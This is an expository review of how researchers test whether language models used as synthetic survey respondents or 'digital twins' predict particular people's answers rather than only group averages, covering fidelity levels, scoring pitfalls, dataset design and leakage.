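# Measuring whether language models predict the choices of particular people

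## What it means for a model to match people, and to match one person

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Because its training text contains so much human opinion, argument and anecdote, a model can fill in a questionnaire roughly as a person might. Social scientists, pollsters and market researchers have begun to use models in place of some of their human respondents. They call these substitutes silicon samples, synthetic respondents or human surrogates.

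A language model that stands in for people can match a group's answers without matching each person's. Suppose a survey asks how far strangers can be trusted, on a scale from 1 to 7. A model may reproduce a country's average rating, or even the share of people who choose each number, and still fail to predict whether a particular woman in Ohio would say 2 or 6. How much that failure matters depends on what the model is used for.

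### Answering as somebody

To simulate a respondent, a researcher writes a prompt (the text given to the model) that describes a person and then asks the question and lists its response options. The description is called a persona and can be very short. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, wrote first-person backstories with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican" and had the model complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used an interview format. Their prompts began with a few questions and answers about details such as the participant's age, nationality and education. The transcript of a psychology experiment followed, and the model had to predict the participant's responses in it.

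A digital twin is a model with a much fuller persona, made from data about one real person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines its task as answering new questions as that person would. The questions need to be new because looking up an answer the person has already given takes no prediction.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the prompt for their digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They instructed the model to answer "as if you are the person described", to stay consistent with the person's earlier answers, and to allow for human limits and biases. They then gave it a persona, made up of the person's own answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters in total. In the published example, a Midwestern woman aged 30 to 49 strongly disagrees that she is talkative, agrees a little that she is reserved, and would buy a large bottle of Purex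 laundry detergent at $5.98. The new questions came next, with the answers left blank and a template for filling them in. The researchers checked each output and queried the model again if an answer was missing or out of range.

This procedure does not train the model in the strict sense, which would mean changing its internal weights. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes the twins as trained on information about individuals, and Peng and colleagues also use the word, but their standard twin is an off-the-shelf model given a long prompt.

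The template also makes it easy to check what the persona contributes. Peng and colleagues replaced the full record with either 14 demographic facts or a placeholder containing no information, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. With the placeholder, anything the model gets right must come from what it has learned about people in general.

### One answer, or a probability for every option

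A researcher can let the model write an answer, which is a single draw from its probabilities, or read the probabilities directly. For the trust question, this means reading the probability the model gives to each answer from "1" to "7". Argyle and colleagues read the probabilities for votes, adding up those for different spellings of a candidate's name.

A model's probabilities carry more information than a single answer drawn from them. If a model gives 0.40 to "2" and 0.35 to "3", the answer "2" alone doesn't show that "3" was almost as likely. Binz and colleagues use this extra information by scoring a model on the probability it gave to what the participant did.

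A model's probabilities are not always available, though. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, point out that many providers release them only for the few most likely words, so some response options may have no probability. A model may also begin with "My answer is", and then the probabilities for its first word reveal little. Long lists of options can require many runs of the model. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), each distribution over a choice among 300 airports takes 300 to 900 runs. A common workaround is to ask the model to write out a percentage for every option.

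The best method for getting survey answers from a model depends on whether the researcher wants to match individuals or groups. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on four political surveys, using 32 million simulated answers from ten models. Forcing the model to pick one valid option generally predicted each respondent's answer best. Asking the model to write out probabilities best reproduced the spread of answers within groups.

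One reason is that many models put nearly all their probability on a single option, even when they can describe the full spread of answers quite well. The type of model affects this. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a post-trained model is a base model trained further, usually to follow instructions as an assistant or to reason step by step.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a post-trained model from OpenAI, for a random whole number between 1 and 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. They then gave it the same persona and opinion question 50 times, and for 57% of persona-question pairs it gave the same answer every time. When they pooled one answer from each of 100 personas, the average total variation distance from the real survey results was 0.46, meaning that on average 46%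 of answers would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. The distance fell to 0.22 when they asked the model how the public would answer. They also asked base models and their post-trained versions to draw from a given distribution. In all three model families compared, the base models came closer to it on average, though the base models also often missed it.

This repetition is a serious fault in a simulated population, because real people with the same demographic description disagree with one another. It does less harm to a prediction about one person, because a best guess doesn't need to change from call to call, but the researcher can't tell from the repeated answers how uncertain the guess is.

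### Behavioural alignment and its three levels

Researchers use the term "behavioural alignment" for the similarity between a model's responses and people's responses to the same tasks. "Alignment" has a better-known meaning in AI safety, where it means that a system complies with human values and intentions. Binz and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two senses, as do Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*.

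Behavioural alignment can conflict with what people want from an assistant. People misremember, misjudge odds and contradict themselves, and a model with high behavioural alignment would make the same errors in the same situations. Shah and colleagues stress that reproducing a pattern of behaviour does not identify the mechanism that generates it, so a model that gives the same answers as people may reach them differently.

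To say how close a match is, it helps to split each answer in two. An item is one question or choice, put to people and to the model alike. The item mean is the average human answer to it. A person's deviation is that person's answer minus the item mean. So for every person and every item,

answer = item mean + deviation.

Say four people rate their trust in strangers at 2, 3, 5 and 6. The item mean is 4, and their deviations are −2, −1, +1 and +2. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this split to define three levels of fidelity:

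- **Item-mean fidelity:** the model's average prediction for the item equals the human average. Predicting 4 for all four people achieves it.
- **Distributional fidelity:** the predictions also have the spread and shape of the human answers. Predicting 6, 5, 3 and 2, in that order, achieves it, although every one of those predictions is wrong.
- **Individual fidelity:** each person's predicted deviation matches that person's own. Only 2, 3, 5 and 6, in that order, will do.

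In practice, each level is a matter of degree, and a model can meet the last one only so far, because someone who answers 2 today may well answer 3 next month.

Most published studies do not test whether models match individual people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as human surrogates, 52 of which were empirical studies that applied the models' predictions. By the review's criteria, 35 of the 52 tested item-mean fidelity and nothing higher, and 11 tested distributional fidelity. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

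### From simulated samples to simulated individuals

Researchers have focused on populations since the practice began. Argyle and colleagues (*Political Analysis*, 2023) worked with GPT-3. Because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population, they gave the model backstories from a survey that is representative, a method they named silicon sampling. The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of vote V given background B, and the survey supplies P(B), how common each background is. Multiplying the two and adding up over backgrounds gives an estimate for the population.

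Argyle and colleagues took their backstories from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For 2012, Mitt Romney's vote share was 39.1% in the simulated sample and 40.4% among the human respondents. Donald Trump's simulated share was 43.2% for 2016, against 47.7% among the respondents, and 47.2% for 2020, against 41.2%. They then broke the results down by sex, church attendance, age and race. They argued that a model deserves trust only if it reproduces the patterns of association within and between such groups, a property they called algorithmic fidelity.

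"Out of One, Many" does not claim to simulate individuals, and says that algorithmic fidelity does not imply the ability to do so. Its vote study still gives an early hint about individuals, because it paired each respondent with a simulated counterpart. The two agreed in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. But the backstory given to the model included the respondent's party identification. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, whose party nearly settles their vote, and only 53% to 62% among pure independents, not far above a coin toss.

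Simulating particular people became a research programme in 2024. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interviewer talk with each of them for two hours, starting with their life story. To simulate each person, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt. Participants and their simulations then completed the same surveys, economic games and experiments, and the participants repeated them two weeks later so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person was. On the General Social Survey, a standard US attitude survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

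Individual answers from that project are available only after a review, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*. In early 2025 they put about 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over four waves. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on bias, and the last wave repeated some earlier questions. Peng and colleagues later invited the same panel back for 19 new studies, in which the answers of language-model "twins" corresponded only weakly to those of the people they simulated.

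### Who needs which level

A pollster mostly needs the population levels. On a yes-or-no question, the item mean is the share who say yes, and it fixes the whole distribution. On a question with five options, the pollster needs the full distribution for each group that the poll reports on. A model can be wrong about which respondent gave which answer, as long as its errors are not concentrated in one group. That condition is hard to meet. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

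An experimenter planning a study wants to know which version of a message or task will have an effect worth testing. Toubia and colleagues name such pilot work as a main academic use of simulated answers. The experimenter needs to estimate the difference in an item's mean between the two conditions, and the spread of answers, which determines how many participants the real study needs. If the standard deviation of simulated answers is half that of human answers, the same difference looks twice as large relative to the spread, and the usual formula gives only a quarter of the participants the study needs.

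Whether a firm that sells simulated customers needs to match individuals or only averages depends on the product. Ranking ideas for a new toothpaste requires only the average rating of each idea. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated respondents reproduced the human ranking of purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability of repeated human surveys. Some firms promise more than rankings. The polling company YouGov (2026) advertises that its digital twins rest on a "verifiable understanding of real people".

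Deciding which customer gets which offer requires information about deviations, at least enough to tell which customers are more receptive than others. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test with about 330,000 customers in which a bank used twins to help personalise messages. Response rates rose for two kinds of offer. But the bank compared an entire new process with its usual messaging, so the rise cannot show that the twins predicted individual customers correctly.

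Software that acts for somebody has to meet the strictest requirement. Peng and colleagues mention agents that would negotiate, work or even date on a person's behalf. Such an agent has to capture how its user differs from the average person, because one that accepts whatever rent or salary the average person would accept is of little use to anyone far from the average. Ranking people correctly is not enough either, since knowing that a tenant is more cautious than most does not determine how large a deposit to offer. An agent's errors also all affect the same person, whereas a pollster's errors about individuals can cancel out across a thousand respondents.

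## How a population match can hide individual mismatch

Four people, A, B, C and D, taste chocolate, liver and olives and rate each from 1 (hate it) to 7 (love it). Chocolate averages 6, liver 2 and olives 4. Two predictors guess each person's ratings. The mean predictor guesses the three averages for everyone. The swap predictor guesses B's real ratings for A and A's for B, and swaps C's and D's in the same way.

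| Person | Own ratings (chocolate, liver, olives) | Mean predictor | Swap predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 1, 5 | 6, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 3 |
| B | 5, 3, 3 | 6, 2, 4 | 7, 1, 5 |
| C | 7, 3, 3 | 6, 2, 4 | 5, 1, 5 |
| D | 5, 1, 5 | 6, 2, 4 | 7, 3, 3 |

The mean predictor scores well on two measures, even though it has no information about any of the four people. It misses every rating by exactly 1 point. The lowest and highest possible ratings are 6 points apart, so a common scoring method gives it an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. It also gets the pattern of each person's tastes roughly right, as measured by correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. The across-question correlation, computed separately for each person over the three foods, is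 0.98 for A and 0.87 for B, C and D.

The swap predictor matches the histogram of ratings for every food, and therefore the average and spread. For example, two people rate chocolate 5 and two rate it 7 in both the real and predicted ratings. The predictor also reproduces the relations between foods. In both sets of ratings, people who like liver more than average like olives less. But it predicts a 5 for everyone who rated chocolate 7, and a 7 for everyone who rated it 5. For each of the three foods, the across-person correlation over the four people is −1.

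| Check | Mean predictor | Swap predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Item means | exact | exact |
| Spread and histogram of each item | no spread at all | exact |
| Correlations between items | undefined | exact |
| Mean error | 1 point | 2 points |
| Accuracy | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Across-question correlation | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| Across-person correlation | undefined | −1 on every item |

A researcher who cares about error would choose the mean predictor, and one who cares about realistic distributions would choose the swap predictor. Neither predictor can tell who likes chocolate more. (A score that squares the across-person correlation would even give the swap predictor full marks, because −1 squared is 1, so the sign needs checking.)

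### What survives a reshuffle

There are 24 ways to assign four predicted rating sheets to four people, and all 24 give the same item means, histograms and correlations between items, because none of these depends on which sheet goes with which person. The same is true of any statistic a researcher can compute from a pile of human answer sheets and a pile of predicted sheets with no names on either. Such a statistic therefore cannot show that the predictions were matched to the right people.

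Most of the usual checks on simulated samples, including differences in means, distances between distributions, and the reliability of a scale, can't show whether each simulated answer sheet matches the person it is meant to represent. Comparing the correlations between items is more demanding than comparing histograms, because shuffling each item's answers separately across respondents preserves the histograms but usually changes the correlations. Even so, it tests only whether answers to different items are related as they are in human data, not whether each sheet matches the right person.

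Breaking the results down by group only partly helps. If A and B are women and C and D are men, each swap is between people of the same sex, so the predicted averages for women and for men are still exactly right. The group breakdowns in Argyle and colleagues' vote study rule out mix-ups between groups, but not among people in the same group, which in a national survey can include hundreds of people.

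In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) show that a generator can score high on similarity to a population without using any individual's profile. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, had each model fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work, and scored the results from 0 to 1 for similarity to the answers of all 263 employees in the dataset. Four of the five parts of the score would not change if the names on the answer sheets were shuffled, and the fifth uses only differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answer sheets with realistic histograms and correlations, scored 0.82. The researchers had fitted it to the other 163 employees' answers, and it used no profiles. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The near-tie between the best model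 and the copula depends on how the parts are weighted. With more weight on group differences and on a relation between three of the scales, the best model led by 0.80 to 0.70.

Reshuffling can also serve as a test. If a score stays the same when the predictions go to the wrong people, it carries no information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues applied this test to the digital twins of Peng and colleagues. They subtracted each item's mean human answer from every answer and prediction for that item, then squared the correlation between the remainders. They call this score de-meaned R². It was 4.44% when each prediction was matched to its own person. When they reassigned the predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, the score never rose above 0.036%. So the twins contained some information about particular people, but very little.

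### Popular and unpopular items

The mean predictor's across-question correlations are high because nearly everyone likes chocolate more than liver, and a predictor that reflects this shared preference gets the pattern of almost any person's ratings right. The choice of items can raise the correlation further. Suppose the researcher adds sour milk, which all four people rate 1, so the mean predictor's rating is also 1. B's correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.92, and the mean error over all ratings falls from 1 point to 0.75, although the predictor has no new information about how B differs from the others.

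Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), worked out the mathematics of a closely related problem. Sociologists often lacked records on individuals, so they correlated percentages for areas and drew conclusions about people. Using the 1930 US census for people aged ten and over, Robinson found that the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate correlated at 0.946 across the nine census divisions. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. For foreign birth, the two correlations had opposite signs. Divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619. But immigrants themselves were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (about 10% against 3%), and the individual correlation was 0.118.

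Robinson explained that an area's percentages depend only on the totals for each trait, while the individual correlation depends on how the traits overlap. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. With those totals, anywhere from zero to 76,000 people could have been in both groups, and the census counted 4,000. Similarly, in the chocolate example, if the real and predicted answers each consist of two 5s and two 7s, then four, two or none of the predictions could be correct.

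He also gave an equation that links the correlations. Rearranged, it reads:

overall correlation = ηx · ηy · (correlation between areas) + √(1 − ηx²) · √(1 − ηy²) · (correlation within areas)

Here x and y are the two traits, and η² is the share of a trait's variance that lies between areas. The equation also applies to predictions if items replace areas and x and y are the prediction and the answer. In the tasting example, 8/11 of the variance in ratings lies between foods. If a researcher pools all twelve ratings, the swap predictor's overall correlation is 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × (−1) = 5/11, or 0.45. This is clearly positive even though the predictor reverses the differences between people on every food. The mean predictor's correlation is 0.85.

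Real data show the same gap. In the predictions that Ahn and colleagues reshuffled, the average prediction for each of 133 items correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer. After the item means were removed, individual predictions and answers correlated at 0.21, the square root of 4.44%.

The comparison with Robinson's sociologists is limited because they had no individual records and so used areas instead. A researcher who simulates particular people usually has each person's answers and can compute the individual correlation directly. The same people also answer many items, so the researcher can follow one person from item to item. Area data do not allow this because each area contains different people.

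### Why guesses near the average have small errors

The mean predictor has half the error of the swap predictor because it never commits itself. For a single item, the average squared error splits into three parts:

average squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × (predicted spread) × (human spread) × (1 − r)

Spread is the standard deviation, and r is the correlation across people. Only r depends on which prediction is matched to which person. In the tasting example, the human spread is 1 on every food. The mean predictor has no spread, so its squared error is 1. The swap predictor has the right mean and spread, but its r is −1, so its squared error is 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4.

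The formula implies that giving simulated people a realistic spread of answers makes individual predictions less accurate when the model distinguishes people only weakly. A predictor with the right mean and the full human spread has a smaller squared error than the item mean only if r is above 0.5. If r is 0.4, its squared error is 1.2 times the human variance, compared with 1 for the item mean. Shrinking its predictions towards the mean until their spread is 0.4 times the human spread reduces the error to 0.84, the lowest that rescaling can achieve.

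The psychologist Lee Cronbach reached this result when he studied how well people judge one another. In the experiments he examined, a judge filled in a questionnaire the way he thought another person had, and psychologists took the agreement between the two sets of answers as a measure of "empathy" or "social sensitivity". *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), a technical report that became a journal article in 1955, showed that this agreement mixes four components. All four are errors, so lower is better, although two have names that suggest otherwise. The table gives their values for the two predictors, as squared error per person summed over the three foods.

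| Component | Error in judging | Mean predictor | Swap predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | how high the ratings are overall | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | which items get higher average ratings | 0 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | which people give higher ratings overall | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Differential accuracy | how a person departs from others on a particular item | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| Total | | 3 | 12 |

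In this report, item-mean fidelity combines elevation and stereotype accuracy. Individual fidelity requires the other two errors to be small. Cronbach tried the method on data from Cornell University, where eight candidates for interviewing jobs had interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers about the conversation. The candidates predicted well which questions would get higher answers on average, with a mean correlation above 0.7. Their correlations for telling people apart were mostly low, though positive. The data covered eight judges and eight questions, and Cronbach offered the result only as an illustration.

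Cronbach also argued that a teacher who knows IQ scores have a standard deviation of 16 should not spread her guesses about her pupils that widely unless she is a perfect judge. If a judge's guesses vary widely but correlate only 0.40 with the true scores, she can do worse than a judge who guesses the same score for everyone. This fits an earlier finding he cited, in which judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual.

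Cronbach's algebra applies to language models unchanged, because it holds for any table of predictions and answers. He wanted to know whether some judges are better than others, and his judges could draw on having met the person, but a researcher testing a language model wants to know what the persona adds to the model's general knowledge of people. Cronbach's components also don't separate a person's lasting opinions from passing ones, so part of the differential accuracy error may be noise that no predictor could remove.

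The typical answer among people with the same profile can also be a safe guess. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested two models on 15 attitude questions, using 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. It also estimated the typical answer for each profile from the human data. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with that typical answer, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. The participants' own answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the models' answers were more typical of each profile than the participants' were. The typical answer would also have predicted individual participants better than either model did.

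### Averages that describe nobody

Research on learning has a similar problem. Suppose four people practise sorting pictures into two categories. Each person guesses, getting 50% correct, until they suddenly see the rule, and then gets everything right. One sees the rule after the first block of trials, and the others after the second, third and fourth. The group's average climbs steadily from 50% through 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% to 100%. This looks like gradual learning, even though each person went straight from 50% to 100%.

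Psychologists objected to averaging learning curves as early as the 1930s, according to *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists. William Estes took up the objection in the 1950s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises his warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so researchers generally cannot infer the form of the individual curves from the mean. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Averaged learning curves typically follow a single smooth law of diminishing returns, but several such laws joined together fit the individual curves significantly better, often with a brief drop in performance between one law and the next.

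A language model that simulates these experiments can also match the group without matching individual learners. If it gives every simulated learner a 75% chance of being right in the third block, it matches the group average. It also matches the distribution of answers on each trial, because when answers are only right or wrong, the average determines the distribution. But the simulated learners improve gradually, while real learners improve suddenly. Researchers have to follow individual learners from trial to trial to see this difference.

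The averaging problem only partly resembles the tasting example. Averaging hides the shape of individual behaviour, while the swap predictor gets every sheet right but assigns the sheets to the wrong people. A model could produce realistic sudden learners, with the right mix of early and late ones, and still fail to predict which participants would learn early. Predicting individuals in such a task therefore requires more than avoiding the averaging problem.

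### The right spread on the wrong people

If four people rate chocolate and the ratings are two 5s and two 7s, they could come from two people who always say 5 and two who always say 7, or from four people with identical tastes who waver between 5 and 7. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) points out that variation across a population cannot distinguish these cases. The paper draws on an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word, and later chose again. A person's two choices were usually closer to each other than to other people's choices, so the people did differ. Comparing variation within and between respondents shows whether a simulated population contains distinct individuals, but not whether those individuals match the real people they are meant to represent.

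Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė studied one item, "I don't like changes", closely enough to see where the spread in the models' answers came from. Thirty employees had each rated it once from 1 to 5: eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4, for a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The researchers then ran 31 models up to 20 times on each person's profile. The profile listed facts such as age, education and job, along with the person's ratings of how much was changing at work and how relevant the changes were to them, but none of their answers to the questionnaire.

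GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, behaved like the mean predictor, answering 2 in 552 of 560 runs. Its mean of 1.99 was close to the human mean of 2.07, but the standard deviation between its simulated people was 0.07. Its errors would still look small, because answering 2 for all thirty people misses by only 0.6 points on average.

The answers Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave for its simulated people had a standard deviation of 0.95, slightly more than the human figure. But they closely tracked one item in the profile, which was how relevant the person had said the changes at work were. The less relevant the changes, the more the model had that person dislike change, with a correlation of −0.94. Among the 263 real employees, that correlation was −0.14. One woman had rated the relevance at 2 out of 10 and answered 3 on dislike of change, but the model gave her a 5 in twelve runs and a 4 in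 the other eight. Another had rated the relevance at 9 and answered 4, the strongest dislike of change in the group, but the model gave her a 2 in nineteen runs and a 1 in the other. Across all thirty people, the model's answers correlated with their own at −0.10.

Most of the other models showed the same tendency. Averaged over the 31 models, the simulated answers correlated at −0.72 with the relevance rating and at 0.05 with the real people's answers. The highest correlation any model reached with people's own answers was 0.26, which chance alone can easily produce with thirty people. The models were also very consistent, with a typical standard deviation of 0.21 between repeated runs on the same profile. Many of these simulated populations would count as made up of distinct individuals by the comparison that Murthy and colleagues recommend, but the differences between those individuals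 were almost unrelated to the differences between the real people.

This example covers one item and a small group, and was chosen as an illustration. Because each person answered only once, we can't know how much of the variation in their answers a perfect model could have predicted. Still, the difference between −0.72 and −0.14 is hard to explain as noise. The models' predictions tied dislike of change to certain kinds of people far more strongly than people's answers justify.

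### What published studies have checked

These problems would matter less if researchers routinely compared their predictions for each person with that person's own answers, but few seem to. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, and only six of the 52 empirical papers they graded tested individual answers.

That count covers only the 52 papers that support using language models in place of people. The review also includes 16 critical papers, which it did not grade, and some of those do test individuals. The grading is also strict. The vote study by Argyle and colleagues counts as a test of item means because it compared only one vote per person.

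A grade also records what a paper tested, regardless of the result. In one of the papers that tested distributions, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated published experiments with two language models and found standard deviations 45% and 52% smaller than in the original human studies.

The six papers that tested individual answers, including those by Park and colleagues and by Toubia and colleagues, all report an average error or an average rate of agreement. The mean predictor reached 0.833 on this kind of score without using any information about the person whose answers it predicted. None of the six papers reports the score that item means alone would have achieved.

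## Collecting answers that allow an individual test

Before testing a model, researchers have to decide whose answers to collect, which questions to ask, and how many times to ask them. These decisions limit what the test can show, whichever score they use. Twin-2K-500, the public dataset of 2,058 Americans, illustrates most of these decisions.

Toubia and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They answered 500 questions in three waves about a week apart, and answered 88 of them again in a fourth wave two weeks later. The researchers built each person's digital twin from the answers to the other 412 questions and had it predict the person's answers to the 88.

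| Type of question | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | persona |
| Personality tests | 279 | persona |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | persona |
| Economic preferences | 34 | persona |
| Classic experiments on biases in judgement | 48 | to be predicted; repeated in wave 4 |
| Whether to buy a product at a given price | 40 | to be predicted; repeated in wave 4 |

### Matching each prediction to a person

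An individual test compares each prediction with the answer of the person it was made for, so every participant needs an identifier that stays the same across waves. Toubia and colleagues split each participant's record into three files: the persona, the first answers to the 88 questions, and the repeated answers from wave 4. Without an identifier linking these files, a researcher could test predictions only at the population level.

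The record also has to include what each person saw. In one of the experiments, participants judge a doctor's decision to operate, after some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. A twin given the wrong version is answering a different question from its human counterpart. The Twin-2K-500 records therefore list the questions each participant saw, in order, with the response options shown.

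Identifiers also let researchers contact the same people again, but privacy limits who can do so. Peng and colleagues could invite the panel to 19 new studies because they had the participants' Prolific IDs. They withheld those IDs and published a separate code that links the old and new answers, so other researchers can analyse both datasets but can't ask the panel new questions.

### Who answers which items

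SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, has a nested design, in which each study has its own participants. In a crossed design, everyone answers the same items.

The choice matters because a deviation can have several sources. Suppose a woman rates her trust in strangers 2 points below the average. She may give lower ratings than other people to most questions, which is called the person signal. She may distrust strangers in particular, which is part of the person-by-item signal. Or she may have had a bad day or misread the scale, which is noise. The person signal and the person-by-item signal together make up the stable signal, the part of her deviation that would recur if she answered again. What a researcher can separate depends on the design:

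| Design | What the answers can separate |
|---|---|
| Each person answers one item, once | the item mean from everything else |
| Each person answers one item, twice | stable signal from noise, but not the person signal from the person-by-item signal |
| Everyone answers many items, once | each person's average deviation from the rest, which mixes person-by-item signal with noise |
| Everyone answers many items, twice | person signal, person-by-item signal and noise |

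Ahn and colleagues estimated all three parts from the repeated answers to the 49 items in Twin-2K-500 that have ordered scales with fixed endpoints. The person signal accounted for 6.4% of the variance in deviations, the person-by-item signal for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%. If the participants had answered only once, about 92% of the variance would have been a single unexplained remainder, with no way to tell how much of it a better model might predict.

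The number of items matters too, because a person's average deviation becomes stable only over many answers. Based on the Twin-2K-500 figures, an average over four items would contain about 23 units of leftover question-specific variance and noise (92 divided by 4), against 6.4 units of person signal. Over 37 items, the leftover falls to 2.5 units. A survey with four suitable questions therefore can't reliably identify who tends to answer high or low.

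Few real datasets are fully crossed. In Twin-2K-500, 21 of the 49 items come from experiments in which each person saw only one version, so each participant answered 37 of the 49. For example, nobody judged both the successful and the failed operation, so the data can't show whether the people who were lenient about one would have been lenient about the other. Nested collections have a similar gap between studies. If participants answer several questions within a study, a researcher can estimate who tends to give high answers in that study, but not whether the same people would give high answers in another one. However, nested collections cover far more outcomes. SocSci210 has 5,998, while the Twin-2K-500 data that Ahn and colleagues used has 126 items.

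### What to hold out

A model should predict answers it has not seen, but "not seen" can mean at least three things.

One option is to hold out people, so that the model learns from some participants' answers to a question and predicts how others answered it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested their fine-tuned models this way in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the revised paper on their interview study. They divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with a model trained on the other four. Success supports the claim that a model can fill in a question for people who skipped it or never received it. It doesn't show that the model could predict answers to a question nobody has answered, because the model has already learned from other participants how, say, religion relates to answers to this question.

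Holding out items, as the original Twin-2K-500 test did, supports a different claim, that a researcher can ask a twin further questions without contacting the person again. How widely the claim applies depends on how much the new questions differ from the old ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, made the difference fairly large. They used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years with two kinds of questionnaire: core surveys that are repeated regularly, on subjects such as health, work and politics, and one-off surveys on particular topics. In one task, the persona contained core answers from before 2023, and the model predicted answers to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024. In the other, the persona contained one-off answers from before 2023, and the model predicted core answers from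 2023. Keeping the two kinds apart is important because core questions recur, so a model given a person's earlier core answers could often have copied last year's answer.

The most demanding option is to hold out whole studies, with new materials and sometimes new people. This is closest to the task of a firm that wants to predict how customers will react to an advertisement nobody has seen. Peng and colleagues tested known people in new studies. In SocSci210, both the studies and their participants can be new, and the conclusion depended on what was held out. Fine-tuned models clearly beat an untuned model on the experiments used in their training, but not on the 40 held-out experiments.

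Holding out a random tenth of all answers gives the easiest test, because the training data then contain the same person's answers to other items in the study and other people's answers to the same item. A good score would be little evidence of how well the model predicts answers from new people, to new questions or in new studies.

### Keeping the answer out of the model's reach

Even with a careful split, the model may get the answer from information it would not have in real use, a problem called leakage.

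The simplest filter removes the target question from the persona. Ahn and colleagues compared all 2,058 Twin-2K-500 personas with their list of 49 items and confirmed that the personas did not contain the answers. But this check misses questions that ask almost the same thing. For example, the General Social Survey asks whether sex before marriage is wrong, and also whether it is wrong for people in their early teens. Someone who says "not wrong at all" to the second question has more or less answered the first.

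Park and colleagues used two filters for personas made from survey answers. One removed only the target question, and the other removed the whole module of related questions. When they predicted a personality trait, they removed every question about that trait from the same test. The drawback of stricter filters is that they also remove related answers that a real user might legitimately have.

Researchers who choose new targets from Twin-2K-500 need to take similar care. The dataset measures conscientiousness twice, once within a 44-question test of five personality traits and once with a separate eight-question scale. Withholding only the first leaves much the same information in the persona. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, predicted the answers to the 44-question test from different parts of the Twin-2K-500 record. The questions most strongly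 associated with the five traits did nearly as well as the full record, and occasionally better. A few closely related questions can therefore account for most of the accuracy, and a researcher should identify them before crediting the model with a broad understanding of the person.

**Experiments described in the training data.** One Twin-2K-500 experiment tests anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Participants see a high or low number and then estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number influenced the human estimates, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Zhang and Ma found the same with other models, one of which answered 54 in 99.95% of cases.

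Here the model's knowledge made the twins less like people. In other experiments it could help, because a model trained on descriptions of a famous result can predict which way the average answer should move. Published averages don't reveal how a particular participant deviates from them, so this leakage threatens tests of item-mean fidelity more than tests of individual fidelity. Published individual answers are a greater danger to tests of individual fidelity. Twin-2K-500 has been freely available online since 2025, so the training data of later models may include the answers they are supposed to predict.

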